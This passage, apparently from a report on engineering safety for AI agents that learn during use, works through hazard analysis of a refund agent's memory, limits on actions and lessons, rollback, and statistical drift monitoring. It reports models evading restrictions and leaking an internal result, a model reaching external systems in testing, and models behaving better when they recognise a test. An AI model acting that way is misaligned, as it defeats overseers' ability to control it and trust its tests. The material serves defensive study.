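Senczyszyn and colleagues concluded that the drone was safe to deploy in winds up to 4.5 metres per second, with obstacles like those in training. This is too generous by their own definitions, because they had listed coming within 0.25 metres of an obstacle as a hazard, and the drone did that even in still air. The tests were also small. If 95% means 19 flights out of 20, a drone with a true failure rate of one flight in five would do at least that well about 7% of the time.

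They then planned further training in stronger winds, with a penalty for flying too close, followed by another round of analysis. A developer can repeat the tests after each round of training, but could hardly repeat them after every task if the agent learns from each one. The researchers leave it to future work to monitor the drone and adjust its limits during operation.

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* applies three methods to a language-model coding agent inside a generic AI company, reconstructed from public documents. STECA (Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis) checks published plans for gaps. The plans named a controller with authority to expand an agent's deployment but none with authority to restrict it. They also named nobody to keep the rules behind the sandboxes and access controls up to date. STPA showed that staff could shut an agent down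 too late, either because the alert reached them late or because their decision procedure took too long.

The third method, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), examines how ordinary variation in people's work can combine into an accident when nothing has failed. In one pattern, the same pressure to be productive leads staff to relax permissions, monitoring and code review at about the same time. In another, the company upgrades the model overnight while the monitors are still calibrated to the old one.

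Another FRAM pattern describes an adaptation loop that nobody designed. The agent writes code, tests and documentation, staff merge them, and the agent reads them as context for its next task. The codebase thus acts as a memory, and any bias the agent has can end up in the tests that should catch it. These patterns are hypotheses, and confirming them would take operational data that only the companies have. FRAM also assumes that nobody, including the agent, is trying to bypass the controls.

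*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, by Barrett and colleagues, addresses a narrower problem, in which a human is the controller and the AI is part of the process the human controls. It excludes automated AI controllers and systems that modify their own training or architecture. The analysis therefore doesn't cover an agent that pays refunds by itself, even if the agent has no memory.

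### A refund agent with a memory

Suppose an online shop lets an agent handle refund requests. The shop's policy is to pay only if the customer returns the item within 30 days, and staff must approve any refund above $200. After each case, a language model writes a one-sentence lesson, and the memory software saves it if the customer gave a high rating. For each new request, the software puts the three most similar lessons into the agent's prompt.

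The two losses the shop wants to avoid are paying money it doesn't owe and keeping money it owes. The hazards are that the agent is paying refunds the policy forbids or refusing refunds the policy requires. The control structure has two loops.

| | Refund loop | Adaptation loop |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Controller | The agent | The memory software |
| What it controls | Orders and payments | The agent |
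| Actions | Pay a refund, refuse it, pass the case to staff | Save a lesson, delete one, put lessons in the prompt |
| Feedback | Order records, customers' messages | Case records, customers' ratings |

The two loops feed each other, because the cases the agent handles become the memory software's feedback, and the lessons the software selects become part of the agent's context. The shop's staff control both loops by writing the refund policy and deciding what the software may save.

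The adaptation is Type III because the lessons affect refund decisions and can be any sentence, so nobody can check them all beforehand. If staff approved a fixed list of lessons, "apologise before explaining the policy" would be Type I, because it is safe at any time. "Refund this kettle without a return" might be safe only during a product recall, which would make it Type II. A memory limited to customers' preferences looks like Type 0, but it could still affect refund decisions by storing a preference such as "prefers refunds without questions".

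The third step is to examine the memory software's actions one at a time. The table gives one unsafe control action for each, with the constraint that follows from it.

| Action | Unsafe control action | Safety constraint |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Save a lesson | The software saves a lesson from a case in which staff had temporarily waived a check, as if it applied generally | The software must store each lesson with any temporary instruction behind it |
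| Delete a lesson | The software doesn't delete a lesson when the policy behind it ends | The software must remove every such lesson before the next case |
| Put lessons in the prompt | The software adds only lessons about paid refunds when the policy forbids the refund requested | The software must add the current policy alongside the lessons |

The memory experiments make the third unsafe action the most plausible, since stored records of harmless successes weakened agents' refusals. The second is easier to trace to a loss.

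In March the shop recalls a faulty kettle, and staff tell the agent to refund it without a return. Customers are pleased, and the software saves the lesson "For kettle complaints, refund at once without asking for a return." The recall ends in April. Staff remove their instruction from the prompt, but the designers gave them no way to tell the memory software that the recall is over. In May a customer complains that a different kettle is noisy. The software retrieves the lesson, the agent refunds $40 without a return, and the customer gives a high rating. The software then saves a second lesson with the same advice.

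Every refund is well under $200, so none goes to staff for approval and they see nothing unusual. If 20 customers a week get a kettle this way, the shop pays out $800 a week that it doesn't owe. Every part has worked as specified, as in the chemical reactor. The design has no way to update the memory when the policy changes, and an analyst could have found that gap in February without predicting any particular lesson.

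The example is easier to analyze than many real agents because its memory software is separate. Some agents decide during a task what to write down, so one language model runs both loops. Diemert and Weber warn that their method might not suit designs that don't divide roles the way theirs does. An analyst could still separate the loops by action, treating a saved note as part of the adaptation loop and a payment as part of the refund loop. But a model that misreads the policy while paying a refund may write the same misreading into its notes, so the adaptation loop can't be relied on to correct the refund loop.

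### When the agent changes after the analysis

Most of the February analysis still applies in May, even though the refund agent has changed since then. Paying a forbidden refund is unsafe whatever the agent's reasons, and the table of unsafe control actions doesn't depend on which lessons the agent has stored. The analysts would need to revisit the table if the agent gained a new tool, engineers changed the memory software, or the shop switched to another model. Somebody at the shop would normally know about these changes.

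The reply is weaker for Type III adaptation, because the analysis establishes only that someone or something must check each lesson during operation, and doesn't do the checking itself. Diemert and Weber describe their method as a design-time one and suggest that design-time analysis might be adequate when the adaptations are well defined, but free-text lessons are not well defined. A second language model could check the lessons, but it would be another controller that needs its own analysis, because it could approve a bad lesson or reject a good one.

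Other researchers have combined analysis before use with calculations during operation. One method they cite starts with a fault tree, a diagram of how component failures combine, and uses the system's sensor data to update the estimated probability of failure. This approach suits hardware because engineers can measure how often a component fails, but nobody has comparable failure rates for sentences in an agent's memory.

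The analysis also covers only the loops the analysts found. Suppose the refund agent adds a remark to each customer's record and reads it the next time the customer makes contact. Those remarks are a second memory, and none of the three constraints applies to them. To find such loops, analysts should trace everything the agent can both write and later read, whether or not its designers call it memory.

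### When analysts disagree

Two analysts could draw the refund agent's control structure differently. One treats customers as part of the environment, which sends requests and ratings. The other treats them as controllers, because their ratings determine which lessons the agent keeps. The second analyst is much more likely to notice that a group of customers could teach the agent to pay more improper refunds by rating every one highly.

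*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, the study of the coding agent, accepts that this will happen. It calls its results one defensible application of each method, and argues that such methods still rely on analysts' judgements but make them open to audit. A language model suggested the study's initial loss scenarios, and a second instance grouped them into types. The researchers reviewed the results, and caution that using a model this way can skew which scenarios people consider.

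Diemert and Weber thought their modelling steps and checklists made the analysis more repeatable, because every analyst must at least consider the same causes. They had no second group of analysts for comparison, and say they can't rule out widely different results. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) proposes a formal structure for loss scenarios, to help beginners who get stuck and reviewers looking for gaps. *STPA Scenarios New Approach* (Thomas, 2024) reported that the approach had been tested for eight years. A common format makes two analyses easier to compare, but the disagreement about customers starts earlier, in the second step, where analysts decide who counts as a controller.

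Disagreement between analysts matters less if a company combines their hazard lists than if it has to choose one. If two analysts each find 70% of the hazards, and what one misses is independent of what the other misses, together they find 91%. Analysts who learned from the same handbook tend to miss the same hazards, so the shop would gain more from a second analyst with a different background, such as someone who investigates refund fraud.

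## Which changes can be limited, locked or undone?

The shop kept losing money on kettle refunds because the agent still applied a lesson from a recall that had ended. The shop could have limited which payments the agent can make, which lessons it can keep, or how long a lesson lasts. Each of these limits has gaps and makes the agent less useful in some way.

### Limits on what the agent can do

Ordinary software can check an agent's requests to use tools and reject some of them. Permissions list the tools and accounts the agent may use, a spending cap blocks payments that would exceed a set total, and an approval rule holds an action until a person agrees to it. Lessons the agent saves in its notes can't loosen these limits, because the software that enforces them doesn't read the notes. But the limits weaken if the agent can edit the settings or if people relax them to save time, as many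 Claude Code users have.

For the refund agent, the payment software could require either a scanned return or an entry on the shop's current recall list. The noisy kettle was not on the list in May, so a refund without a return would fail even if the agent followed the lesson. A cruder limit would cap refunds without a return at $200 a week. It would let through refunds for five $40 kettles and send the other fifteen to staff, who would probably notice the pattern. The software should also add up refunds by order, or the agent could split a $300 refund into two payments.

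These rules work because software can recognise "paying without a return" as an action. The shop's other hazard is keeping money it owes, which a filter can't prevent because it can block a payment but can't make the agent offer one. A filter also can't stop the agent from misstating the policy to a customer. Run-time assurance, the engineering counterpart of these limits, relies on a verified backup controller, but the shop has only staff who may take hours to answer.

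An approval rule also needs a way to decide which actions a person should see. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts tool calls by whether somebody can reverse them. Calls that only read data are R0. A change is R1 if the agent's operator can restore the earlier state exactly, and R2 if a repair leaves a small difference that the operator accepts. Destructive changes within a closed system are R3 by default. R4 covers anything sent to outsiders and any call the software doesn't recognise. The software asks a person to approve any call rated R2 or higher.

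Waghmare and Sufi applied this policy to recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. In 1,209 ordinary runs, it would have required approval for 1,904 tool calls, about one in five. Only 119 of those runs succeeded without needing approval. A simpler policy based on whether a call reads or writes would have required 1,895 approvals, so the finer classes did not reduce interruptions. Frequent interruptions are a problem because people who approve many prompts tend to stop reading them.

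The classes are also open to dispute. Sufi reviewed 148 tools, mostly by approving an AI's suggestions in batches. He agreed with the original class for 75 and put 67 in a higher one. Some of the disagreement was about whether outsiders might have seen a change and who could reverse it.

### Approving lessons, tools and prompts

Limits on learning can catch some problems that limits on actions miss, because a bad lesson that is never stored can't affect later cases. *MemGuard* (2026) lists what a system should judge before it stores a lesson: whether the task succeeded, whether evidence supports the lesson, whether the agent can carry it out, and whether it applies to other cases. The kettle lesson would pass the first three checks but fail the last.

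In *VerificAgent* (Nguyen, Desai and colleagues, 2025), an agent practised on 50 office tasks and saved lessons as it went. Experts then corrected or deleted the wrong lessons, with suggestions from an AI, and froze the memory. Nguyen and colleagues report that this procedure nearly doubled the agent's success rate on 64 test tasks in Word, PowerPoint and Excel, and reduced harmful actions. The gain comes from both having a memory and correcting it, so it doesn't show how much the corrections alone contributed. The method suits jobs that an agent can practise beforehand, but it is harder to apply to an agent that saves a lesson after every customer.

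A shop with too many lessons to review could check a lesson only when a payment depends on it. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) argues that the right amount of checking depends on the consequences of the action. The same lesson may justify acting at once when the stakes are low, checking first when they are higher, and declining without a check when they are very high.

Suppose a note has a 5% chance of being out of date, in which case the shop loses the whole refund, L dollars. A $0.50 check catches nine out of ten outdated notes. Staff then handle those cases without mistakes, at $5 each.

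| Choice | Expected cost in dollars |
| --- | --- |
| Pay on the strength of the note | 0.05L |
| Check the note first | 0.50 + 0.045 × 5 + 0.005L |
| Pass the case to staff | 5 |

Refunding immediately is cheapest below about $16, checking first is cheapest from there to $855, and passing the request to staff is cheapest above that. The agent would therefore check before refunding a $40 kettle. But it would never check a note about a $10 filter, even if the note were wrong and the agent used it twenty times a week, because the calculation treats each refund separately.

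The shop should also keep its instructions apart from the agent's notes. It can put the refund policy in a system message that the memory software can't edit, and label the lessons as records of past cases. This keeps the software from overwriting the policy or losing it in a summary. But the model reads both as text, so a lesson can still outweigh the policy. When Shao and colleagues told an agent that its memories were only for reference, it regained only some of the refusals it had lost.

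Someone can approve a tool or prompt file and sign it with a secret key, and the agent's software then won't load any file that doesn't match its signature. The agent can still write a new tool, but it can't use the tool until someone signs it. A signature shows who approved a file and that nobody has altered it since, but it doesn't show that the file is safe for every task. The folder-copying program in Shao's study could have had a valid signature and still deleted a company's files. The shop also needs to lock the model version, because a provider can update a model without changing its name.

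Even a complete record of approved updates can hide drift. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, points out that the criterion for choosing updates may change too. If customers come to expect free refunds and rate the agent accordingly, every lesson in the record will have met the standard in use when it was approved. Reviewing and signing lessons resembles following a change plan for a medical device, except that the device manufacturer describes its changes in advance, while the shop sees each lesson only after the agent has written it.

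Strictly removing bad lessons can make agents much less useful. Mao and colleagues tested their protection for skill libraries with and without the rule that retires skills involved in harm. With the rule, the agents did harm in six of 150 later tasks and completed 61. Without it, they did harm in eight and completed 91. The rule prevented harm in two tasks but reduced completed tasks by 30, which is worthwhile only if the harm is serious.

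### Training that protects refusals

Developers can restrict which changes training makes to a model's weights, even though nobody can review those changes line by line. At each training step, the method in *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) computes one gradient from the customer's data and another from a single safety example. It then removes the part of the customer's gradient that conflicts with the safety gradient.

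The two-weight model used earlier to explain forgetting, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, started with both weights at 1. Learning the answer 3 for the input (1, 0) made it get the old answer, 2 for (1, 1), wrong. Training on the new example changes the weights along (1, 0). Subtracting the part of that change that lies along (1, 1) leaves (½, −½), which raises w₁ and lowers w₂ by the same amount. Training in that direction ends with w₁ = 3 and w₂ = −1, and both answers are then right. If the customer wanted the answer 3 for (1, 1) itself, the subtraction would leave nothing, and the model couldn't learn it.

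Projection is also used in control engineering, where it keeps a gain within a range that engineers can check. The projection described here blocks certain directions of change but doesn't check the resulting behaviour.

Related methods have reduced the loss of safety with little harm to performance on the new task. *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* (2025) constrains training so that the model's internal response to harmful prompts stays the same. Harmfulness stayed low even when 20% of the training data was unsafe, and accuracy held steady or improved on tasks such as classifying topics and solving maths problems. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that ordinary fine-tuning on school maths problems substantially weakened safety in two small models. Its own method preserved much more of that safety and kept maths scores competitive.

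*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) tried removing some of a model's weights before fine-tuning. The researchers then trained each model on Dolly, one of the harmless datasets that had weakened refusals in the 2023 experiments, and scored the models' answers to harmful requests, with higher scores for more harmful answers.

| Model | Ordinary | With weights removed |
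| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.300 | 0.036 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.204 | 0.083 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.224 | 0.153 |

The reduction was 88% for the smallest model and 32% for the largest. Three models are too few to establish a trend, but these results give no reason to be confident that the method would work on much larger ones.

A model can also be repaired after training. Shao and colleagues gave further safety training to a model that had trained itself, which raised its rate of safe answers from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original rate. Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, left the weights unchanged and searched for short phrases that, when placed at the start of an agent's replies, would steer it toward refusing harmful requests. They report large safety gains with no loss of effectiveness on web and coding tasks.

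Developers can undo a weight change exactly if they store it separately. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) keeps the original weights and puts the change in small extra matrices, so deleting these matrices restores the old model. LoRA can also make a model safer. Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, trained such matrices only on safety data and found that general performance was preserved.

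Most of this evidence concerns refusals after one round of training, in models far smaller than the leading commercial ones. A model can pass such tests and still misbehave when a prompt resembles its training data. Protecting refusals wouldn't have helped with the kettles, because a request for a $40 refund isn't something a model learns to refuse as harmful.

### Letting lessons expire

The longer a bad lesson stays in memory, the more tasks it can affect. When Mao and colleagues gave their agents malicious tasks early in an episode, the agents did harm in 40.7% of the harmless learning tasks, compared with 19.8% when the malicious tasks came late. Mixing harmless tasks into the same updates did not remove the unsafe skills.

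Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Remembering More, Risking More*, compared eight kinds of memory in simulated offices, including a medical practice and a university registrar. After every 200 messages, they tested a copy of the agent on the same 40 requests. They counted a violation, such as revealing one patient's details to another, only if the same model without memory had answered safely. Violations rose to 30% to 50% with memories that kept material for a long time and searched it broadly, but stayed at roughly 10% to 20% with a short-term memory. The researchers chose requests that had caused trouble in a pilot, so these rates are much higher than an office should expect. They warn that the broader designs are also more useful.

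The survey *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) describes three rules for forgetting. A system can drop notes by age, by how rarely it retrieves them, or by an overall importance score. The second rule would keep the kettle lesson, because the agent uses it twenty times a week. Its advice would also outlast a 30-day age limit, because each refund in May produces a new lesson with the same advice and a fresh 30 days. The shop would need each lesson, and any lessons copied from it, to expire when the instruction behind it does.

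Deleting a note may also leave its content elsewhere. *MemCut* (2026) planted 456 secrets in agents' memories, each with a trail of related evidence. Even after a model had deleted ten further passages that might reveal the secret, 39% to 76% of the secrets could be recovered from what remained. The secrets were hand-made and their trails deliberate, but a shop that deletes the kettle lesson may also leave the same advice in its remarks on individual customers.

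Expiry, like leakage in an adaptive controller, erases useful learning. Leakage reduces a gain gradually, but an expired note disappears at once, even if it was the only note that recorded a refusal. *When Should LLM Agents Forget?* (2026) recommends making both storage and deletion auditable and reversible where possible.

An agent can keep long memories while a filter stops some of them from reaching the model. Al-Tawaha and colleagues built a filter that examines the retrieved notes before the model answers. It caught 97% of violations in the medical practice and 98% at the registrar. Judging from the published averages, nearly half of its alarms in the medical practice and about 60% at the registrar were false. If the agent answers without its memory after each alarm, it often ignores useful notes unnecessarily.

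### What rollback can't restore

A reset clears everything the agent has learned. *MemEvoBench* (2026) found that unsafe behaviour dropped substantially when the agent's evolved memory was removed. Rollback returns the agent to a checkpoint, which is a saved copy of it, so it loses only the changes made since that copy was saved.

*AgentRewind* (2026) saves the agent's context together with its files and the rest of its environment, because restoring only one would leave the context and the environment mismatched. It also keeps a memory of the failed attempt. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) separates information that was true only during the abandoned attempt from knowledge that still holds after a rollback. For example, an agent should forget that a file exists if the rollback removed it, but it can remember that a command doesn't work.

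None of this reverses what the agent has done outside the saved environment. According to Waghmare and Sufi, exact restoration requires a full record of the earlier state, the authority to write it back, and that no outsider has seen or acted on the change. Restoring a file can also erase other people's work, as it did in their tests when somebody had edited the file after the agent. Merging the two versions instead kept later edits that were in a different paragraph from the agent's, and left overlapping edits for a person to resolve.

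*Always-On Agents* (2026) calls rollback the rarest capability in the memory systems it surveys. Undoing outside effects such as payments is rarer still. If the shop rolls its agent back to 30 April, the agent loses the lessons it learned in May, but customers still have the money it wrongly refunded. To find those customers, the shop needs software that records, when it pays each refund, which lesson influenced it. The shop could then list the 60 wrong refunds made over three weeks, worth $2,400 in total, and decide whether to ask for the money back. Many shops wouldn't, since the customers did nothing wrong.

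Rollback can cause a second loss. If the agent refunds $40, crashes and restarts from a checkpoint made just before the payment, it has no memory of paying and pays again. Payment services often block duplicates by comparing requests, but *ACRFence* (2026) found that restored agents write requests that differ from the originals and so get past these checks. The shop's software should therefore generate each request's identifier from the order number instead of letting the model write it. If the connection fails before the service replies, *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) recommends getting evidence from the service about what happened, because retrying without it can create a duplicate.

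### The hazard of an agent that can't adapt

The table applies the limits to the kettles, assuming 20 wrong refunds a week from the start of May. The weekly clearing covers every data store the agent reads, including its notes on customers.

| Limit | Money wrongly paid | Cost to the shop |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | $800 a week | None beyond the refunds |
| Payment needs a return or a listed recall | $0 | Staff must keep the recall list current |
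| $200 weekly cap on refunds without a return | $200 a week | In a real recall, most customers wait for staff |
| Lessons expire after 30 days | $800 a week | Useful lessons expire too |
| Lessons expire with the instruction behind them | $0 | Software must link every lesson to its source |
| Memory cleared every Monday | At most $800 in total | The agent relearns everything each week |
| Memory frozen in February | $0 | The agent learns nothing from later cases |

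Freezing the memory keeps out new errors, such as the bad lesson in this example, but it also lets old notes go out of date. Suppose that in June the payment provider changes the format of refund requests. An agent that still follows a February note on the old format will send requests that fail, and customers won't receive money the shop owes them. MemGuard gives a similar example, in which a hint about an old version of a tool keeps returning to the prompt long after the tool has changed. Freezing also gives up the gains from experience, such as the extra bugs that SE-Agent fixed with its memory.

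A shop can reduce this conflict by limiting the agent's actions more strictly than its learning. Once the payment software issues refunds only for returned items or items on a recall list, the agent can safely learn how to word an apology or find an order from a partial number, because a bad lesson of this kind can't cause a payment. Lessons about when to refuse a refund still need review before the agent stores them, because the payment software can't detect a refund that the agent should have offered but didn't.

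## How can supervisors tell that an agent's behaviour has shifted?

In STAMP, a supervisor needs a correct process model of whatever it supervises, and feedback keeps that model up to date. Leveson cites a basic principle of systems theory, that no control system performs better than its measuring channel. In a public water supply, for example, the amount of chlorine left in the water gives a quick indication of contamination, while laboratory analysis of samples is slower but more accurate. Supervisors of agents can similarly choose between a quick, rough automated check of each action and a slow, full safety test, which describes the agent only as it was on the day of the test.

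A measurement can also be missing without anyone realising. The U.S. lost a Milstar satellite because of a typing error in a data file used to steer the launcher. Each developer thought somebody else was testing the software with the actual file, but nobody was. The same could happen if a provider tests its model without a customer's stored notes, and the customer assumes the provider has tested the whole agent.

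### How many trials a comparison needs

Suppose an agent broke a rule in 1% of tasks when a shop approved it, and the shop wants to know whether the rate has risen to 2%. It runs n tasks with each version and compares the two rates. The standard error of the difference, meaning its typical size from chance alone, is

√((0.01 × 0.99 + 0.02 × 0.98) / n) = 0.172 / √n

If the shop accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm, the measured difference must exceed 1.64 standard errors. To detect a real rise 80% of the time, the true difference must be 0.84 standard errors above that. A true difference of 0.01 therefore has to equal 2.49 × 0.172 / √n, which gives about 1,800 trials per version. The shop would expect about 18 violations from the old version and 36 from the new one.

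Changes in rarer violations take more trials to detect. A rise from 0.1% to 0.2% takes about 18,500 trials per version. A shop that runs 300 tasks without seeing any violation can conclude only that the true rate is probably below 1%.

Most published tests are much smaller. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) calculates the smallest change that a typical set of questions can detect 80% of the time. With 30 questions about self-interest, each in six wordings, it was about 3 percentage points for a model that nearly always gave the safe answer, and 6.5 to 11 points for models whose answers varied more. With 35 harmful requests it was 11 to 23 points, which is larger than many of the increases in the memory experiments. Halving the smallest detectable change takes four times as many questions. A better judge would hardly help, because most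 of the noise came from the models' own randomness.

Giving the old and new versions of an agent the same requests shows more than comparing their overall rates. *RADE* (2026) proposes measuring the share of requests whose outcome changed between versions. Suppose that, of 400 refund requests, the new version pays eight that the old one refused and refuses eight that the old one paid. The refusal rate is the same, but 4% of the outcomes changed, and a person can read those sixteen cases.

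Some of those changes may be random. Kaplan cites a study in which two OpenAI models gave answers that differed from their earlier ones 2.8% and 7.0% of the time, with no update in between. The shop therefore needs a null test, which runs the old version twice and measures how much its answers differ. *RADE* also recommends adding fresh requests to the fixed set, and notes that the measure misses changes in an answer's wording when its type stays the same.

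### When every task changes the agent

If an agent saves a lesson after each task, each trial tests a different controller. Suppose the rate at which it breaks a rule climbs steadily from 1% to 3% over 1,800 tasks. The average is 2%, but the agent now in use breaks the rule 3% of the time.

The shop can avoid this by copying the agent's memory, starting every trial from that copy and discarding whatever the trials write. The trials then all test the same controller, but the working agent has changed by the time they finish. Repeating the test after every task would take 1,800 trials for each real customer. In practice the shop has to test at intervals and assume that the agent changed little in between. That assumption fails if a single lesson can change the agent's behaviour.

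Testing the effect of particular memories takes less work. *DriftGuard* (2026) measures how a stored memory changes the agent's next action: whether the agent picks a different tool, gives it different arguments, or changes which calls it makes or their order. It then measures whether the change affected security or the task's outcome. This test would reveal the kettle lesson, because the agent skips the return, but only if somebody runs it on a kettle complaint.

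### Alarms on a running agent

Supervisors can also monitor the agent's real work for shifts in behaviour. *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) recommends sequential change detection, a method from industrial quality control. Software scores each interaction, updates a running total and raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold.

To detect a rise in the violation rate from 1% to 2%, the classic version adds 68 points for each violation and subtracts 1 for each clean task, and the total never goes below zero. A violation is about 68 times as strong evidence for the 2% rate as a clean task is for the 1% rate, because ln(0.02/0.01) is about 68 times ln(0.99/0.98). At a 1% rate the total loses an average of 0.31 points per task, so it keeps returning to zero. At 2% it gains an average of 0.38 points per task, so it climbs. The table gives approximate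 averages.

| Alarm threshold (points) | Tasks between false alarms | Tasks before it detects a rise to 2% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 300 | 7,000 | 600 |
| 400 | 21,000 | 850 |
| 500 | 60,000 | 1,100 |

Raising the threshold by 100 points makes false alarms about a third as frequent but delays detection by about 250 tasks. At a threshold of 400, the agent breaks the rule about 17 times before the alarm. If the rate of violations jumped to 10%, the alarm would come after about 70 tasks.

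These figures assume that the checker detects every violation. If it misses half of them, an agent that breaks the rule in 2% of tasks appears to do so in only 1%, and the total keeps returning to zero. At a threshold of 400, the alarm would take about 21,000 tasks to sound instead of 850. A shop that knows how many violations its checker misses can recalculate the points for the lower rates, and detection then takes roughly twice as long as with a perfect checker. The figures in the table also assume that violations are independent, but one bad lesson can cause twenty violations in a week. Xie stresses that an agent's interactions depend on one another, so the alarm should account for what has already happened. After an alarm, supervisors may have to suspend guarantees based on the old behaviour and establish new ones.

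An agent that is supposed to learn is harder to monitor, because its normal behaviour changes too. In *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026) simulated five agents that asked each other questions and stored the answers, some of which went out of date. Alarm limits based on early behaviour raised repeated false alarms as the agents learned, while limits recalculated from the latest 200 steps mostly avoided this. The researchers then made one agent start giving useless answers. The recalculated limits detected the change when it happened over 10 steps. When it was spread over 800 steps, the limits shifted along with the agent's behaviour and missed the change, and the other agents gradually became less accurate.

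A monitor that compares an agent's behaviour with its recent average can miss slow drift, because the average shifts too. An average of the last 200 steps lags about 100 steps behind, so if the alarm requires a gap of three standard deviations, it will usually miss a drift slower than about 0.03 standard deviations per step. Helm and colleagues conjecture that every monitor either flags legitimate learning or misses slow sabotage. The problem is less severe for safety violations, because legitimate learning shouldn't make an agent break more rules. A supervisor can therefore use a fixed baseline for violations and a moving one for measures such as task duration.

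### Updates that customers aren't told about

Customers may not know that a model has changed, as with GPT-4o. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes hourly checks on 189 model services from ten providers over more than four months. The researchers requested the probabilities each service assigned to a single token, and found 37 suspected changes at seven providers. They call undisclosed changes pervasive. When they asked two of the providers, both declined to give details, and one added that it makes changes regularly.

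A test that uses the model's output probabilities costs about $0.14 a year, compared with $146 and $332 for two alternatives, but it works only if the provider reveals those probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) offers a test that needs only the model's output. It searches for prompts on which a tiny change to the model can greatly alter the output, then monitors the responses to those prompts. Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025), in *You've Changed*, compare statistical features of the text, such as vocabulary.

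These tests show that something changed, but not whether the change matters, since a provider may only have moved the model to different hardware. They are useful mainly as an inexpensive way to decide when to run the expensive comparison.

### Monitoring whole sequences of actions

Checking actions one at a time can miss a harmful sequence. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal trial of a model built to work for very long periods. The model kept getting around restrictions where earlier models had given up. In one case it published a result it had been told to share only inside the company. OpenAI quickly withdrew the result, but other people had already used it. Elsewhere, each step looked acceptable but the whole sequence was not.

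OpenAI's existing tests had not caught this behaviour. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the incidents and added a monitor that reads the whole sequence and can stop the session and alert the user. It also trained the model to remember instructions better over long tasks. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all the missed ones to be of low severity. The replay covered only a small set of situations, so it is better evidence about known failures than about new ones.

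Spot checks are unreliable because an agent that has gone off task can return to it for a while. *A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery* (2026) therefore defines the start of drift as the step after which no acceptable way of doing the task matches the rest of the run, even if some later steps look normal. *Recursive Governance* (2026) gives the example of an agent that keeps approving 73% of credit applications while its reasons for approving them change. A monitor that counts approvals would miss this change. Reading the agent's stated reasoning might reveal it, though that reasoning may not be what produced the decision.

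### Readings from inside the model

Anyone with a model's weights can measure its internal activity directly, as in the earlier experiments on villain characters and the assistant's character. Kaplan compared such measurements with behaviour in Qwen3.5-9B, a small model that can reason before answering. He fine-tuned it on 6,000 medical questions, varying the share of subtly harmful answers. The table shows, in percentage points, how much less often each fine-tuned version gave the safe answer to questions about self-interest than a version trained only on correct advice.

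| Harmful share of training data | Reasoning on | Reasoning off |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 25% | 0 | 4.7 |
| 50% | 0.9 | 15.0 |
| 75% | 1.2 | 30.4 |
| 100% | 12.1 | 42.9 |

The internal readings moved steadily as the harmful share grew, but the answers given after reasoning barely changed until the share reached 90%. Operators often shorten or switch off reasoning to save money, so an agent could pass its test with reasoning on and then behave much worse when that setting changes. Kaplan recommends testing with and without reasoning. His models were small, and he caused the drift deliberately. Customers who reach a model only through its provider's service can't take internal readings.

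### Models that recognise a test

Language models can often detect when they are being tested, and according to research that Kaplan summarises, larger models are better at it. If a model behaves better than usual in tests, by the same amount before and after an update, comparing the two sets of test results can still reveal a change in its behaviour. The comparison fails if the model's ability to recognise tests also changes.

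Suppose a model recognises half of its tests and never breaks a rule in those. If its true violation rate rises from 1% to 2%, the measured rate rises only from 0.5% to 1%. To detect that change, supervisors need about 3,700 trials per version, compared with 1,800 if the model recognised none of its tests. If the model also learns to recognise three quarters of its tests, the measured rate stays at 0.5%, and no number of trials will reveal the rise.

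Evidence on how often models behave differently when they recognise a test is mixed. Researchers have trained a model to do this, so it is possible. In another study Kaplan cites, reasoning models that mentioned being tested behaved much the same as when they didn't mention it. In his own experiments, the questions that looked most like tests showed no less drift than the others, though he can't rule out an effect. At least one outside evaluator has declined to issue an assessment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation. Monitoring real work avoids artificial questions, but OpenAI's long-running model learned to work around its approval system.

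### When developers say they will test again

Developers' safety frameworks give some conditions for retesting a model. In April 2025, OpenAI adopted tests that it could run more often, because it was improving models frequently and sometimes without major new training. It also committed to reassessing safeguards if new evidence emerged. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, staff record why a model's risks are acceptable and the foreseeable conditions in which that justification may no longer hold. OpenAI treats a one-time capability test as a lower bound on what the model can do in use. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires public Risk Reports, which describe the company's models at the time of publication. Anthropic writes that it can't guarantee it will keep meeting its standard for misaligned models, because models may increasingly detect and manipulate testing.

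These conditions concern the developer's own models and depend largely on its judgement. A customer's agent that collects notes for a year could change a great deal without meeting any of them. Developers also revise the frameworks. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that OpenAI was preparing a new version of its Preparedness Framework in August 2026, after an unreleased model reached external systems during internal testing.

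### How fast supervision has to be

Supervision works only if someone measures and corrects the agent's behaviour before it crosses the boundary. Suppose the shop treats a 3% violation rate as the boundary. The rate starts at 1% and rises by 0.1 points a day, so it reaches 3% on day 20. The shop's test reliably detects only rates of 2% or more, which the agent reaches on day 10. That leaves ten days. In general, the condition is

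time between tests + time to run a test + time to correct the agent < (boundary − smallest detectable rate) / speed of drift

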